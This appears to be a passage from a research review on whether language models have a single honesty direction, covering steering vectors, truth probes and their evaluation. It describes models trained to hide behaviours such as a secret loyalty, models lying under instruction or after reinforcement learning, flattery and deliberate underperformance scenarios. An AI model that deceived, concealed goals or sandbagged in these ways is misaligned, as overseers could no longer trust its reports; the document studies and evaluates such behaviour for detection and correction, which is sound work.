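As with abstentions, an equal shift in logits can look uneven when researchers count answers. If a vector raises the margin by 2.2 on three questions where it starts at −4, −1 and 4, only the second answer changes, because only that margin crosses zero.

| Margin before | Margin after | Probability of the honest answer before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1.8 | 2% | 14% |
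| −1 | 1.2 | 27% | 77% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 98.2% | 99.8% |

Only the second answer flips from dishonest to honest. A researcher who counted flipped answers would conclude that the vector worked on one question out of three, although it changed the margin by the same amount on all three.

This effect is called saturation. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly change when the margin changes. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how fast a token's probability changes with steering strength. For two possible answers, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the rate at which the margin changes, where p is the probability of the honest answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely but only about 0.018 at a margin of −4.

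Saturation cannot explain all the unevenness. In Ying and colleagues' steering experiment, the effects were close to zero on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. Where it was most confident in the right answer, directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability difference between the right and wrong answers by about 0.10, and the general direction lowered it by about 0.11. A uniform effect would have changed this difference equally at every level of confidence, so the model's response must have varied. The effects were also small, since an increase of 0.10 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.1, and the steering mostly changed the model's confidence rather than its answers.

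### Whether successful steering identifies a direction

Failed steering does not refute a single direction, and Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that successful steering can't confirm one, because many different vectors have the same effects. In statistical terms, a steering vector is not *identifiable*, meaning that researchers could not tell which of these vectors is the model's real honesty direction, however much of its output they observed.

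Their main proof extends the local approximation from one margin to all the logits. With V tokens in the vocabulary and d entries in the activation, the slopes form a V × d matrix J(x), called the Jacobian. Steering changes the logits by about αJ(x)v. If there is a vector v₀ for which J(x)v₀ = 0, then

J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v

and the two vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect. All such vectors v₀ together make up the *null space* of J(x). Its dimension is d minus the rank of J(x), which is the number of independent directions to which the logits respond. If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors steer alike.

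The algebra is correct for a single input. But J(x) changes with the input, so v and v + v₀ are equivalent everywhere only if v₀ lies in the null space of J(x) for every x. The proof takes v₀ from the null space of one matrix J and then sets J(x)v₀ to zero for every x without justifying this.

In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath consider many prompts and assume that the prompts share a null space. In their illustration, activations have 4,096 dimensions, and for every prompt, changes along the same 3,200 have an effect while changes along the other 896 have none. If each prompt instead had an unrelated 896-dimensional null space, two prompts would normally be enough to leave no shared null space, because two subspaces of that size in 4,096 dimensions generally meet only at zero.

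Even for a single input, there may be no null space. Vocabularies have around 50,000 tokens and activations around 4,000 entries, so the logits could in principle respond to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect the effective rank to be lower, but their definition of effective rank treats very weak responses as zero, and they did not measure the size of the null space. They also argue by rewriting the activations in new coordinates and adjusting the next layer's weights to match, but they acknowledge that this cannot be done to a model with fixed weights.

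Their experiments compare steering with v and with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random vector perpendicular to v. They used two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three traits: formality, politeness and humour. For each trait, they computed v from 50 pairs of prompts and generated ten texts for each of 100 new prompts. They scored the texts with simple rules based on typical words, sentence length and other features of style. The average scores under the two vectors differed by 0.05 to 0.16 standard deviations, which they consider negligible.

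This test is easy to pass. Venkatesh and Kurapath scaled the random part so that the sum was about as long as v. But the two parts are perpendicular, so the length of the sum is √(|v|² + |v⊥|²), which is close to |v| only if the random part is short compared with v. For example, a random part one fifth as long as v makes the sum 2% longer. Even a long random vector would probably have little effect on a single trait. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length one typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any given direction. It can therefore lie outside the null space and change many other aspects of the output while leaving the trait almost unchanged.

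A small difference between two vectors also means little unless the vectors have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with the random part alone, which has no connection to the trait, and it achieved 95.6% to 101.5% in their comparison, about as well as the fitted vector. Random vectors are unlikely to steer that well, so probably none of the vectors changed these scores much.

The test is even less informative about individual inputs. Across prompts, the scores under v and v + v⊥ were only weakly correlated, with coefficients from −0.03 to 0.41. In another experiment with four types of prompts, including emails and ethical dilemmas, the two vectors differed by 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations. All 24 comparisons exceeded 0.2, the limit Venkatesh and Kurapath had used for negligible differences. Even the differences on ordinary prompts exceeded it, so the change of context can't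 be the only reason for them.

Still, a simpler argument for their conclusion does not need a shared null space. Researchers test steering on a limited number of questions and often record one margin for each. With 500 questions, the effects of a vector v are, to a first approximation, 500 numbers of the form α g(x) · v. If activations have 4,096 entries, one could add any of at least 3,596 independent directions to v without changing these numbers. Even a complete record of these effects therefore leaves the direction of v largely undetermined. The alternative vectors may have different effects on new questions or on other parts of the output, so tests in more contexts would rule out many of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath likewise suggest that data from several environments could help to identify a direction.

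If the 500 gradients are linearly independent, some vector raises all 500 margins by exactly the same small amount, whether or not the model has an honesty direction. Uniform steering effects can therefore be evidence for such a direction only on questions that weren't used to construct the vector.

Experiments confirm that quite different vectors can have the same effect, as with the prompt types that Braun and colleagues compared. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied models that had to learn what a codename meant, for instance that "City 12345" stands for London. Steering vectors trained for this purpose from different random starting points had low cosine similarity with each other. They also had very low similarity with the obvious candidate, the activation for the real concept minus the activation for the codename, even though that vector worked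 well in early layers too.

Steering results identify the right location for an edit no better than they identify the right direction. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) revisited the truthfulness experiments of Li and colleagues, who had steered the attention heads whose probes were most accurate. At first, the choice of heads seemed to matter. With Li and colleagues' method, steering 16 heads selected by probes made Alpaca's answers both truthful and informative much more often than steering 16 heads chosen at random from 1,024.

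Wang and Veitch then replaced the difference-of-means vectors with edits trained directly to favour truthful answers over false ones. With these edits, the same random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and nearly as well as training across all the heads. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five each did this well, and none of the five had a particularly accurate probe. The edits could therefore make the model truthful through heads with no special connection to truth. However, they were more flexible than most honesty steering because, unlike a fixed steering vector, they could adjust their strength to the input.

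## One honesty mechanism, poorly estimated

We would expect uneven steering if a single direction u drove honesty but the vectors in the experiments only approximated it. The part of each vector that does not lie along u would change other features, which would make the model more honest on some inputs and less honest on others. A vector closer to u should therefore steer more evenly and more strongly.

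### Removable errors and confounds

Researchers can miss u by using too few contrast pairs or taking them all from one narrow situation. They may also add the vector at the wrong layer or strength, or fit it to detect honesty when they want to change it. More data, more varied data or a better method would remove these errors. A confound is harder to remove, because averaging the pairs doesn't cancel a feature that accompanies honesty in nearly all of them.

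Suppose each pair gives an activation difference of u plus random noise five times as long as u. Averaging over n pairs divides the length of the noise by √n, so the cosine similarity between the average and u is about

1/√(1 + 25/n)

The similarity is 0.20 for one pair, 0.71 for 25 pairs and 0.95 for 250. Suppose every difference also contains 0.75w, where w is perpendicular to u, has the same length, and represents obedience to an instruction. Adding pairs still removes the noise, but the similarity levels off at 0.80 because the average approaches the direction of 0.8u + 0.6w, the vector that backfired on flattery in the earlier example.

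*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that larger datasets give better steering vectors. For a vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger ones kept improving as the strength rose. The difference of means also became shorter as the dataset grew, as expected if noise averages out. The same strength setting therefore changes the activations less when the vector comes from a larger dataset, which may explain part of the pattern.

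The choice of estimation method matters too. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers a simple case in which the two halves of every pair differ by the same fixed vector. The difference of means recovers this vector. The main axis of variation, which Zou and colleagues mostly used, can point in a different direction because it follows whatever varies most. A classifier finds roughly the right direction, but its vector is much too short.

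Small samples are a poor explanation for the unevenness in the opinion and personality experiments, because Braun and colleagues' vectors hardly changed between draws of 200 or more examples. The choice of layer is a more serious worry in general, since Braun notes that a vector loses much of its power far from the layer where it was extracted. But Tan and colleagues searched a second time for the best layer, which makes layer choice an unlikely cause on their least steerable datasets. Casademunt and colleagues tuned both layer and strength, and 306 pairs steered no better than one. If poor estimation explains their modest results, the fault therefore probably lies in what the pairs contained.

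### The best probe and the best steering vector

The direction that best detects honesty is generally not the one that best changes it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, a paper about brain recordings. They distinguish a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from several measurements, from the signal's *pattern*, which gives its strength in each measurement. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal s plus a heartbeat d, and another records only the heartbeat:

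x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second sensor's reading from the first's gives the signal s exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). But the signal reaches only the first sensor, so its pattern is (1, 0).

Suppose an activation has two entries, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is honesty and d is formality. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises honesty by 1 and leaves formality unchanged. The filter (1, −1) is a perfect probe for honesty because x₁ − x₂ = s, but adding it to the activation raises honesty by 2 and lowers formality by 1. That change in formality could help in one context and hurt in another.

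A difference of means estimates the pattern, provided that other features balance out between the two groups. The best linear probe is the filter. Sadeghi and Becker studied the directions between them with the formula

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ_W is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group, and I is the identity matrix. The ∝ means that only the direction matters. When λ is very large, λI dominates Σ_W and the direction approaches Δμ. If Σ_W has an inverse, the direction approaches Σ_W⁻¹Δμ as λ approaches zero, which is the best detector under the assumptions described earlier. In practice, Σ_W has no inverse because activations have more dimensions than there are examples. The direction then approaches the part of Δμ that lies in directions along which examples from the same group do not vary.

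Another example from Haufe and colleagues shows what λ does. Two groups have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second entry alone carries no information about the group. But its noise is correlated with the noise in the first entry (the variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance is −0.30), so a probe can use the second entry to cancel some of that noise. With τ for the average variance, the formula gives these directions:

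| λ | Direction |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) |
| τ | (1, 0.41) |
| 10τ | (1, 0.05) |
| Very large | (1, 0) |

The best probe gives the uninformative entry twice the weight of the informative one, which raises the correlation between score and group from 0.83 to 0.92. If the noise had the same variance in every direction, the probe could not use one entry to cancel noise in the other. The two ends would then coincide, as Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*.

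Sadeghi and Becker tested Δμ itself and 13 values of λ, from τ/1000 to 1000τ. They used the three models from their abstention experiment, with true and false answers from TruthfulQA and positive and negative customer reviews.

As in the abstention experiment, they compared directions only at strengths with equal side effects, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more. They measured side effects by how far steering shifted the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, and held every direction to the same small average Kullback–Leibler divergence.

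Detection worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and dropped to between 0.60 and 0.89 at Δμ. Steering worked best much closer to Δμ, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. On TruthfulQA, the direction at λ = τ changed the margin between the true answer and the best false one 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did, and no direction clearly outperformed Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay at least as far towards Δμ as the best probes.

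Most of this pattern follows from assuming that only the component of a push along Δμ affects the answer. A direction's effect is then proportional to its cosine similarity with Δμ, multiplied by the strength the budget allows. Directions at the probe end had similarities of only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed them just 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength it allowed for Δμ. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00.

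*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar gap for tool use. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe separated two kinds of reasoning step with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.945 for the difference of means. When the experimenters used vectors of equal length to discourage tool use on maths problems, average tool use was 1.235 with the probe direction and 0.235 with the difference of means. So a probe direction that classifies very well but steers badly is not evidence against a single direction.

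However, this does little to explain the uneven results, because Tan and colleagues, Braun and colleagues, and Casademunt and colleagues all steered with differences of means, the kind of vector that Sadeghi and Becker's results favour.

Their experiment is also narrower than the question about honesty. TruthfulQA was the only source of data on truthfulness, and its labels don't depend on what the model believes. All the directions came from one formula with one adjustable number, so there could be a better steering vector that the formula can't produce. Equal side effects on Wikipedia sentences do not guarantee equal side effects on the test questions.

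Δμ did not always steer best either. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same template for probing and steering and dropped an instruction from the steering prompt, the effect of Δμ on Gemma's answers fell from 0.56 to 0.19. The direction at λ = τ then steered 1.3 times as well as Δμ. In the abstention experiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ in two of the three models.

### A vector from a model's own confessions and denials

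If poor estimation were the main problem, a carefully built vector should work in contexts outside its training data. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built such a vector for Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the system prompt gives the model a role and describes a failure from an earlier session, such as overlooking a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about the failure. Each scenario has two versions, differing only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

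The model wrote its own answers to both versions (*on-policy* data), so the dishonest answer in each pair contains an actual attempt to hide something, whereas Zou and colleagues used the same true statement in both halves of each pair. Herbster and colleagues averaged the activations over each answer and fitted a logistic regression to separate honest from dishonest answers. The resulting direction was close to the difference of means, the kind of vector that steers best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94. In a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the similarity was 0.80.

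Herbster and colleagues then steered at each of Llama's 80 layers with a range of strengths, on 112 new scenarios with an instruction to deceive. Another language model rated the answers for honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. They picked the layer and strength with the highest honesty among those that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. The best layer was 26 in Llama and 32 of 64 in Qwen, while steering worked poorly at very early and very late layers. Choosing the settings on the test scenarios inflates the scores there, but the later tests in other contexts used the same settings.

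They applied the vector in three ways. Let v̂ be the vector scaled to length one, ρ = h · v̂ the score of an activation h, and m the cut-off between honest and dishonest scores.

- Fixed steering adds αv to every activation.
- Target steering changes only activations that score below m, and moves them all to the same score s: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂.
- Mirror steering also changes only activations below m, but moves them in proportion to their distance from it: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂.

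Suppose m = 0 and s = 5, and two activations have scores of −1 and −3. Target steering moves both scores to 5. Mirror steering moves them to 1 and 3 with α = 1, and to 7 and 21 with α = 4, the strength Herbster and colleagues chose. Their target steering was also strong, with s set at 36 standard deviations above the mean score of the honest training answers.

The table shows the results for Llama. MMLU, an exam with questions from 57 subjects, here measures damage to other abilities. With the honest instruction and no steering, the model's honesty score was 93.

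| Method | Honesty score, all tokens steered | Honesty score, only answer tokens steered | Honesty on MASK | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Fixed | 75 | 38 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 42 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 42 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

Fixed steering improved honesty about as much as the two selective methods, so the vector's effectiveness did not depend on adjusting the strength to each activation. Mirror steering's main benefit was doing less damage. Target steering lowered the MMLU score by less than one point in Qwen but by 16 points in Llama, because ordinary text in Llama often scored below the cut-off and the method "corrected" activations that had nothing to do with lying.

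On MASK, the benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, target steering cut the share of dishonest answers by about 60%. Wang and colleagues had cut it by about 15% with steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the difference to better training examples and the search for the best layer. All three methods also raised Qwen's honesty on MASK, from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%.

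Herbster and colleagues next steered the two impostors in games of Among Us, where Llama had a motive to lie but no explicit instruction to do so. The other players' share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. They attribute the change to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably reduces ability. But target steering did lower Llama's MMLU score, so some of the impostors' defeats may reflect worse play. The 80% figure is the safer estimate, since mirror steering lowered the score by only about three points.

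The most direct comparison with an earlier vector comes from *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.3-70B to have a hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. They gave the investigator a tool for steering the model with an honesty vector from layer 40, computed from the last token of honest and dishonest replies. Across all models, this tool lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

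Herbster and colleagues tested their own steering vector on the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The investigator succeeded in 83% to 91% of attempts with the new vector, 35% to 39% with the earlier one, and 42% to 44% without steering. Someone who had seen only the earlier result might have concluded that these models had no usable honesty direction.

The comparison does not show which improvement mattered, because Herbster and colleagues changed the examples, the layer, the tokens they recorded and the way they applied the vector all at once. The new vector has also not yet been tested on models trained on example conversations, which Sheshadri and colleagues found harder to expose than models trained on documents. Cooney and colleagues' doubts about what model organisms believe also apply here.

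In the last test, Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Llama's honesty on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The vector from the original model raised it to 79.4% with target steering and 74.6% with mirror steering. Other misbehaviour improved less. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and target and mirror steering lowered it to 24.2% and 20.8%, respectively.

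Herbster and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but strong steering with the old vector could succeed even if it had. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the old vector would still have 71% of its length along the new direction.

### Average gains and individual inputs

These figures don't show how often steering backfired. On MASK, target steering raised Llama's share of honest answers from 53.6% to 81.2%. The same rise could occur if steering made no honest answers dishonest, or if it corrected every existing lie but made 18.8% of all answers newly dishonest. Neither figure, 0% or 18.8%, would count anti-steerable inputs on which steering lowered the margin without changing the answer.

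The gains also varied by type of question, and were largest where the model had to report facts it knew or that the prompt supplied, and smaller for statistics. The better vector steered more strongly, as the estimation reading predicts, but Herbster and colleagues did not test whether it also steered more evenly across inputs.

The vector also may not represent honesty. The two prompts in each training pair differ only in their closing instruction, so the vector may act like an instruction to be truthful. Steering only the answer tokens produced between a quarter and a half of the gain from steering all tokens. Much of the effect therefore came from changing how the model processed the prompt, which included the order to deceive.

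Some vectors act like instructions for tasks simpler than honesty. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that made models perform a task with over 90% accuracy, even though decoding them with the model's own output layer gave incoherent words. A vector of this kind could make a model more honest in many contexts without being the direction that normally controls its honesty.

Training pairs without such instructions would help rule this out. In the blog post *Caught and Corrected*, Glover computed a difference-of-means vector from lies that a model told without being instructed to. Adding this vector overrode an explicit instruction to keep lying, which is hard to explain if the vector represented only obedience.

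Even if Herbster and colleagues' vector represents honesty, its success supports broad control by one direction, but not the exclusivity claim. They only pushed activations along the direction and did not ablate it to see whether the model could still be honest without it. A different vector might have worked as well, as random attention heads often did in Wang and Veitch's experiment.

Two of the four settings use the MASK questions, so the range of contexts is also narrower than it first appears. Herbster and colleagues leave a dedicated test on flattery to future work, and the performance of Ying and colleagues' probes for factual truth fell almost to chance on flattery.

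## Several truth mechanisms for different contexts

A model may use one internal mechanism when it states a fact, another when it has to contradict a user, and a third when it conceals a goal. If so, an honesty vector built from factual questions might not reduce flattery, because it would not represent honesty in general. More data and better methods would improve the vector only for factual questions.

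### Directions, routes and causes

The idea of several mechanisms covers three different possibilities, which have different consequences for steering.

- The model may have several *directions*, so that honest and dishonest activations separate along a different one in each context. This concerns what a probe can read, and it contradicts the detection claim only if no other direction works in every context.
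- Several *routes* may feed one direction. The model might recognise a false answer by recalling a fact in one context and by comparing the answer with the prompt in another, but store the result in the same place. If its behaviour depends on that place, the causal claim is true and one vector can work everywhere.
- Honest behaviour may have several *causes*, so that the model's answer depends on different directions in different contexts. This contradicts the causal claim.

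Even if honesty has several causes, one fixed vector could increase it in every context. Suppose honesty depends on u₁ for factual questions and on u₂ under flattery, where u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. Adding u₁ does nothing under flattery, but adding the unit vector (u₁ + u₂)/√2 achieves 71% of the full effect in both contexts. With k perpendicular directions, the combined vector achieves 1/√k of the full effect in each context, or 32% for ten contexts.

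Separate mechanisms therefore explain weak effects more easily than reversals. Steering with u₁ backfires under flattery only if u₁ and u₂ point partly in opposite directions. If they are exact opposites, no fixed vector can work in both contexts.

### Universal or task-specific truth directions

In 2024, two papers made the case for a representation of truth that holds across many subjects. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, wanted to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany." They found that true and false statements separate along two directions. One of them, t_G, works for both kinds of statement, while the other, t_P, changes sign when the statement contains a negation. True and false statements thus differ by roughly t_G + t_P if they are affirmative and by t_G − t_P if they are negated.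 A probe along t_G + t_P sees a gap between true and false negated statements of

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The gap is zero if the two directions are equally strong and negative if t_P is stronger. The probe can therefore fail, or rank negated statements backwards, even though the general direction, t_G, separates true from false in both cases. A classifier based on t_G detected simple lies with 95% accuracy and more complex lies in realistic scenarios with 82%. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, later found that t_P fades in deeper layers, and they consider the two-direction pattern a transitional stage of processing.

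Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tried to find a general direction by training on more varied data. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset but 54% accurate on others, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on kinds of task absent from the training data, such as summaries. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% from asking the model whether the answers were correct. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

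This suggests that tasks share some information about truth, but 70% is too low to show that they share all of it. The probes also use selected attention heads from several layers, so they do not correspond to one direction in the residual stream. Liu and colleagues left steering tests to future work.

A year later, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly, using seven datasets that ranged from trivia to biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred well between similar trivia datasets but usually poorly between different kinds of task. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself. A more complex classifier, which could choose between 16 small neural networks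 for each input, did no better.

Azizian and colleagues also compared the directions of the probes. Most pairs had cosine similarities below 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal, although 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Adding up the weights of all seven probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data. They take this as further evidence of orthogonality, because overlapping probes would interfere. But seven identical probes would add up to a probe with the same direction, so the result is also compatible with a single shared direction. The failures on held-out datasets are better evidence for task-specific directions.

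*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports similar geometry in five models. No two of the directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most values were within 0.17 of zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest was 0.10, which is small but still about six times the typical value for two random directions in that model's 4,096 dimensions.

The two sides disagree partly because they measured different things. Bürger and colleagues mainly studied statements that researchers had written, while Azizian and colleagues studied whether the model's own answers were correct. A model that gets a sum wrong has usually made a sincere mistake. The signs of a mistake may well differ between arithmetic and trivia, for example if they reflect a calculation slip in arithmetic and an unfamiliar name in trivia. Such differences would be weak evidence about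 whether lying has a common mechanism.

### General and specific directions together

Ying and colleagues propose that both sides are right because activations contain truth directions of every degree of generality. They compared five types of truth: truth by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical fact, logical truth, truth within a work of fiction, and ethical judgement. A language model wrote about 1,200 statements for each type except ethical judgement, for which they adapted 4,000 examples from an existing dataset. They added the flattery dataset, the statements that follow the "dishonest person" prompt, and three scenarios in which a model has a reason to deceive: insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance on a test.

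In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of the five types worked well on the other four. They failed on flattery and after the "dishonest person" prompt, but a probe trained on all the data worked in both cases. Ying and colleagues therefore do not accept failed transfer as evidence against a general direction.

They also question ordinary cosine similarity as a way to compare probes. Activations vary much more along some directions than along others, and a probe's weights along directions with little variation hardly affect its scores. Their alternative weights the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

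cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have two independent entries with variances 1 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so the probes appear nearly opposed. Weighting each entry by its variance raises the similarity to 0.83, because the second entry, where the probes differ, varies little.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary version. This is partly expected, because the weighted similarity is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and probes with similar scores tend to classify alike. The result therefore doesn't explain why only some contexts share a direction. But it shows that nearly perpendicular probes can agree on most examples, which weakens Azizian and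 colleagues' geometric argument.

The joint probe could also succeed without a single shared direction. If each context has its own direction, and activations in one context barely vary along the directions of the others, the sum of these directions separates honest from dishonest examples in every context. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be such a combination. A better test of generality is a context the probe was not trained on, and the evidence there is Liu and colleagues' 70% result and Azizian and colleagues' failures.

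### Transfer below chance

Ying and colleagues had a probe for statements after the "dishonest person" prompt, where true statements count as lies. The probe ranked ordinary facts backwards. A distinct representation of instructed lying might explain this, but Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that such a reversal can have a simpler cause.

In his experiment, a model had to report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true number is also the required answer, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either. With a rival, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1.

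Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. In the last layer, a truth probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of only 0.006 on conversations with rivals. When he trained the probe on both kinds of conversation, its AUROC reached 1.000. One direction therefore still tracked the truth in both contexts, even though the first probe's results almost completely reversed with rivals. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt stated the relevant number, the probe may have just detected a copy of it.

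The same ambiguity affects the data with the "dishonest person" prompt. A probe trained only on this data could learn to associate honesty with false statements, and it would then rank false statements above true ones when tested on ordinary facts. That failure would not be evidence of a separate mechanism for lying.

The joint probe's task is harder because it must score true statements higher after an ordinary prompt and false ones higher after the "dishonest person" prompt. A weighted sum of one feature for truth and one for the prompt cannot do this, because the score gap between true and false statements would be the same after both prompts. The activations must therefore also carry information about how truth and the prompt combine, such as whether the statement fits what the user expects. This could be a general representation of honesty or one of obedience.

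Flattery needs a different explanation, because probes for factual truth were close to chance there, not reversed. Some of the flattering answers may not have been lies, because the invented experts may have changed what the model believed. Llama-3.3-70B switched to the user's answer on 8.5% of questions, and did so less often when it had been more confident in its original answer. A model that weighed an expert's opinion against its own uncertainty would also behave this way. If it came to believe the expert's view, a good honesty probe should not flag its answer as dishonest.

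### Erasing truth directions

To separate general from specific directions, Ying and colleagues repeatedly removed probe directions, first the general ones and then those for groups of related datasets. Next, they trained probes on single datasets using what was left. Most of them still worked well on their own dataset but were close to chance on the others, so Ying and colleagues call these probes' directions domain-specific.

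The paper gives conflicting numbers of directions for this procedure. The main text lists 14 shared directions that the researchers removed before the last stage, while the appendix gives a breakdown that adds up to 22 in one place and a total of 21 in another. The number matters because a direction counts as specific only relative to those already removed. Some specific directions may also reflect quirks of a dataset, such as how a language model worded the false statements.

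A second method, LEACE, removes all linearly readable information about a property while changing the activations as little as possible. Ying and colleagues used it to erase one type of truth at a time and then trained new probes on the other types. The new probes still classified their own type perfectly, but they failed on some of the types that probes had transferred to before the erasure. Which transfers failed depended on the type erased. This suggests that many directions serve some types of truth but not all. Like repeated probing, this method does not show how many directions the model uses.

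The relation between contexts can also change during training. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. Probes for factual and similar truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on flattery in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights. Chat training may therefore have made the models represent flattery less like other kinds of falsehood. If it taught them to trust confident users, this shift might reflect a change in what they believe under pressure rather than a new mechanism for lying.

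### Two sources of a truth signal

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of several routes into one direction. The study used probes to predict whether 12 models' answers to four sets of factual questions were wrong. For example, if a model names Columbia as the capital of South Carolina, the probe reads the activation at the word "Columbia". That activation could contain clues from comparing the answer with the question, as well as clues from the answer itself.

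To tell them apart, Luo and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, here "South Carolina" and "capital". They called an answer question-anchored if this changed the probe's classification and answer-anchored if it did not. Because this test defines the two groups, blocking attention to those words must affect them differently, so the independent evidence comes from the paper's other tests.

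In one of these tests, they replaced the question's key words with those of another question, which should turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The probe's prediction changed much more often for question-anchored answers than for the others. In another test, they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's output changed considerably for question-anchored answers but hardly at all for the others. Even before they sorted the answers, the distribution of how much the probe's prediction depended on attention to the question had two separate peaks, one near zero. Question-anchored answers were also more accurate and were about better-known subjects.

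These two sources of a probe's signal are not two mechanisms of honest behaviour. The interventions changed how the probe classified answers the model had already given. The wrong answers were also ordinary mistakes, so the experiments do not show what determines whether a model outputs what it represents as true.

Because the same probe picked up both kinds of clues, they must overlap with a common direction, though they may not share it completely. With Llama-3-8B on the PopQA questions, one probe had an AUROC of 0.89. Two probes, each specialised in one kind of answer and weighted by a third classifier, reached 0.92. Two ordinary probes combined in the same way reached only 0.89, so specialisation helped a little. If honesty worked like this, a single vector could still steer it in both cases, as long as the experimenter added it after the routes had joined.

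### Steering towards facts

Ying and colleagues' steering experiment with Llama-3.1-8B is more relevant to the causes of behaviour. They steered the model at layer 15 on factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset and measured its preference for the correct answer over a wrong one taken from another question of the same type, such as a different person's name. Directions specific to one dataset slightly strengthened this preference, and those that helped mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction weakened the preference because it made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

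Context-specific mechanisms would produce this pattern, but so would several features of the experiment. The factual questions put the general direction at a disadvantage because it was derived partly from examples of flattery, and the flattery-specific direction did even worse. To test whether flattery has its own mechanism, the researchers would also have needed to steer the model while a user pressed it to agree. If it does, the flattery direction should have helped more than the factual ones in that setting. The SimpleQA questions also gave the model no reason to lie, so the experiment measured its factual knowledge more than its honesty.

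The directions were also probe weights, and Sadeghi and Becker found that a good probe direction often steers worse than a difference of means. A general difference of means might therefore have succeeded where the general probe failed. Ying and colleagues also describe both a single general direction and a run with ten, so it is unclear how much of the general information they tested.

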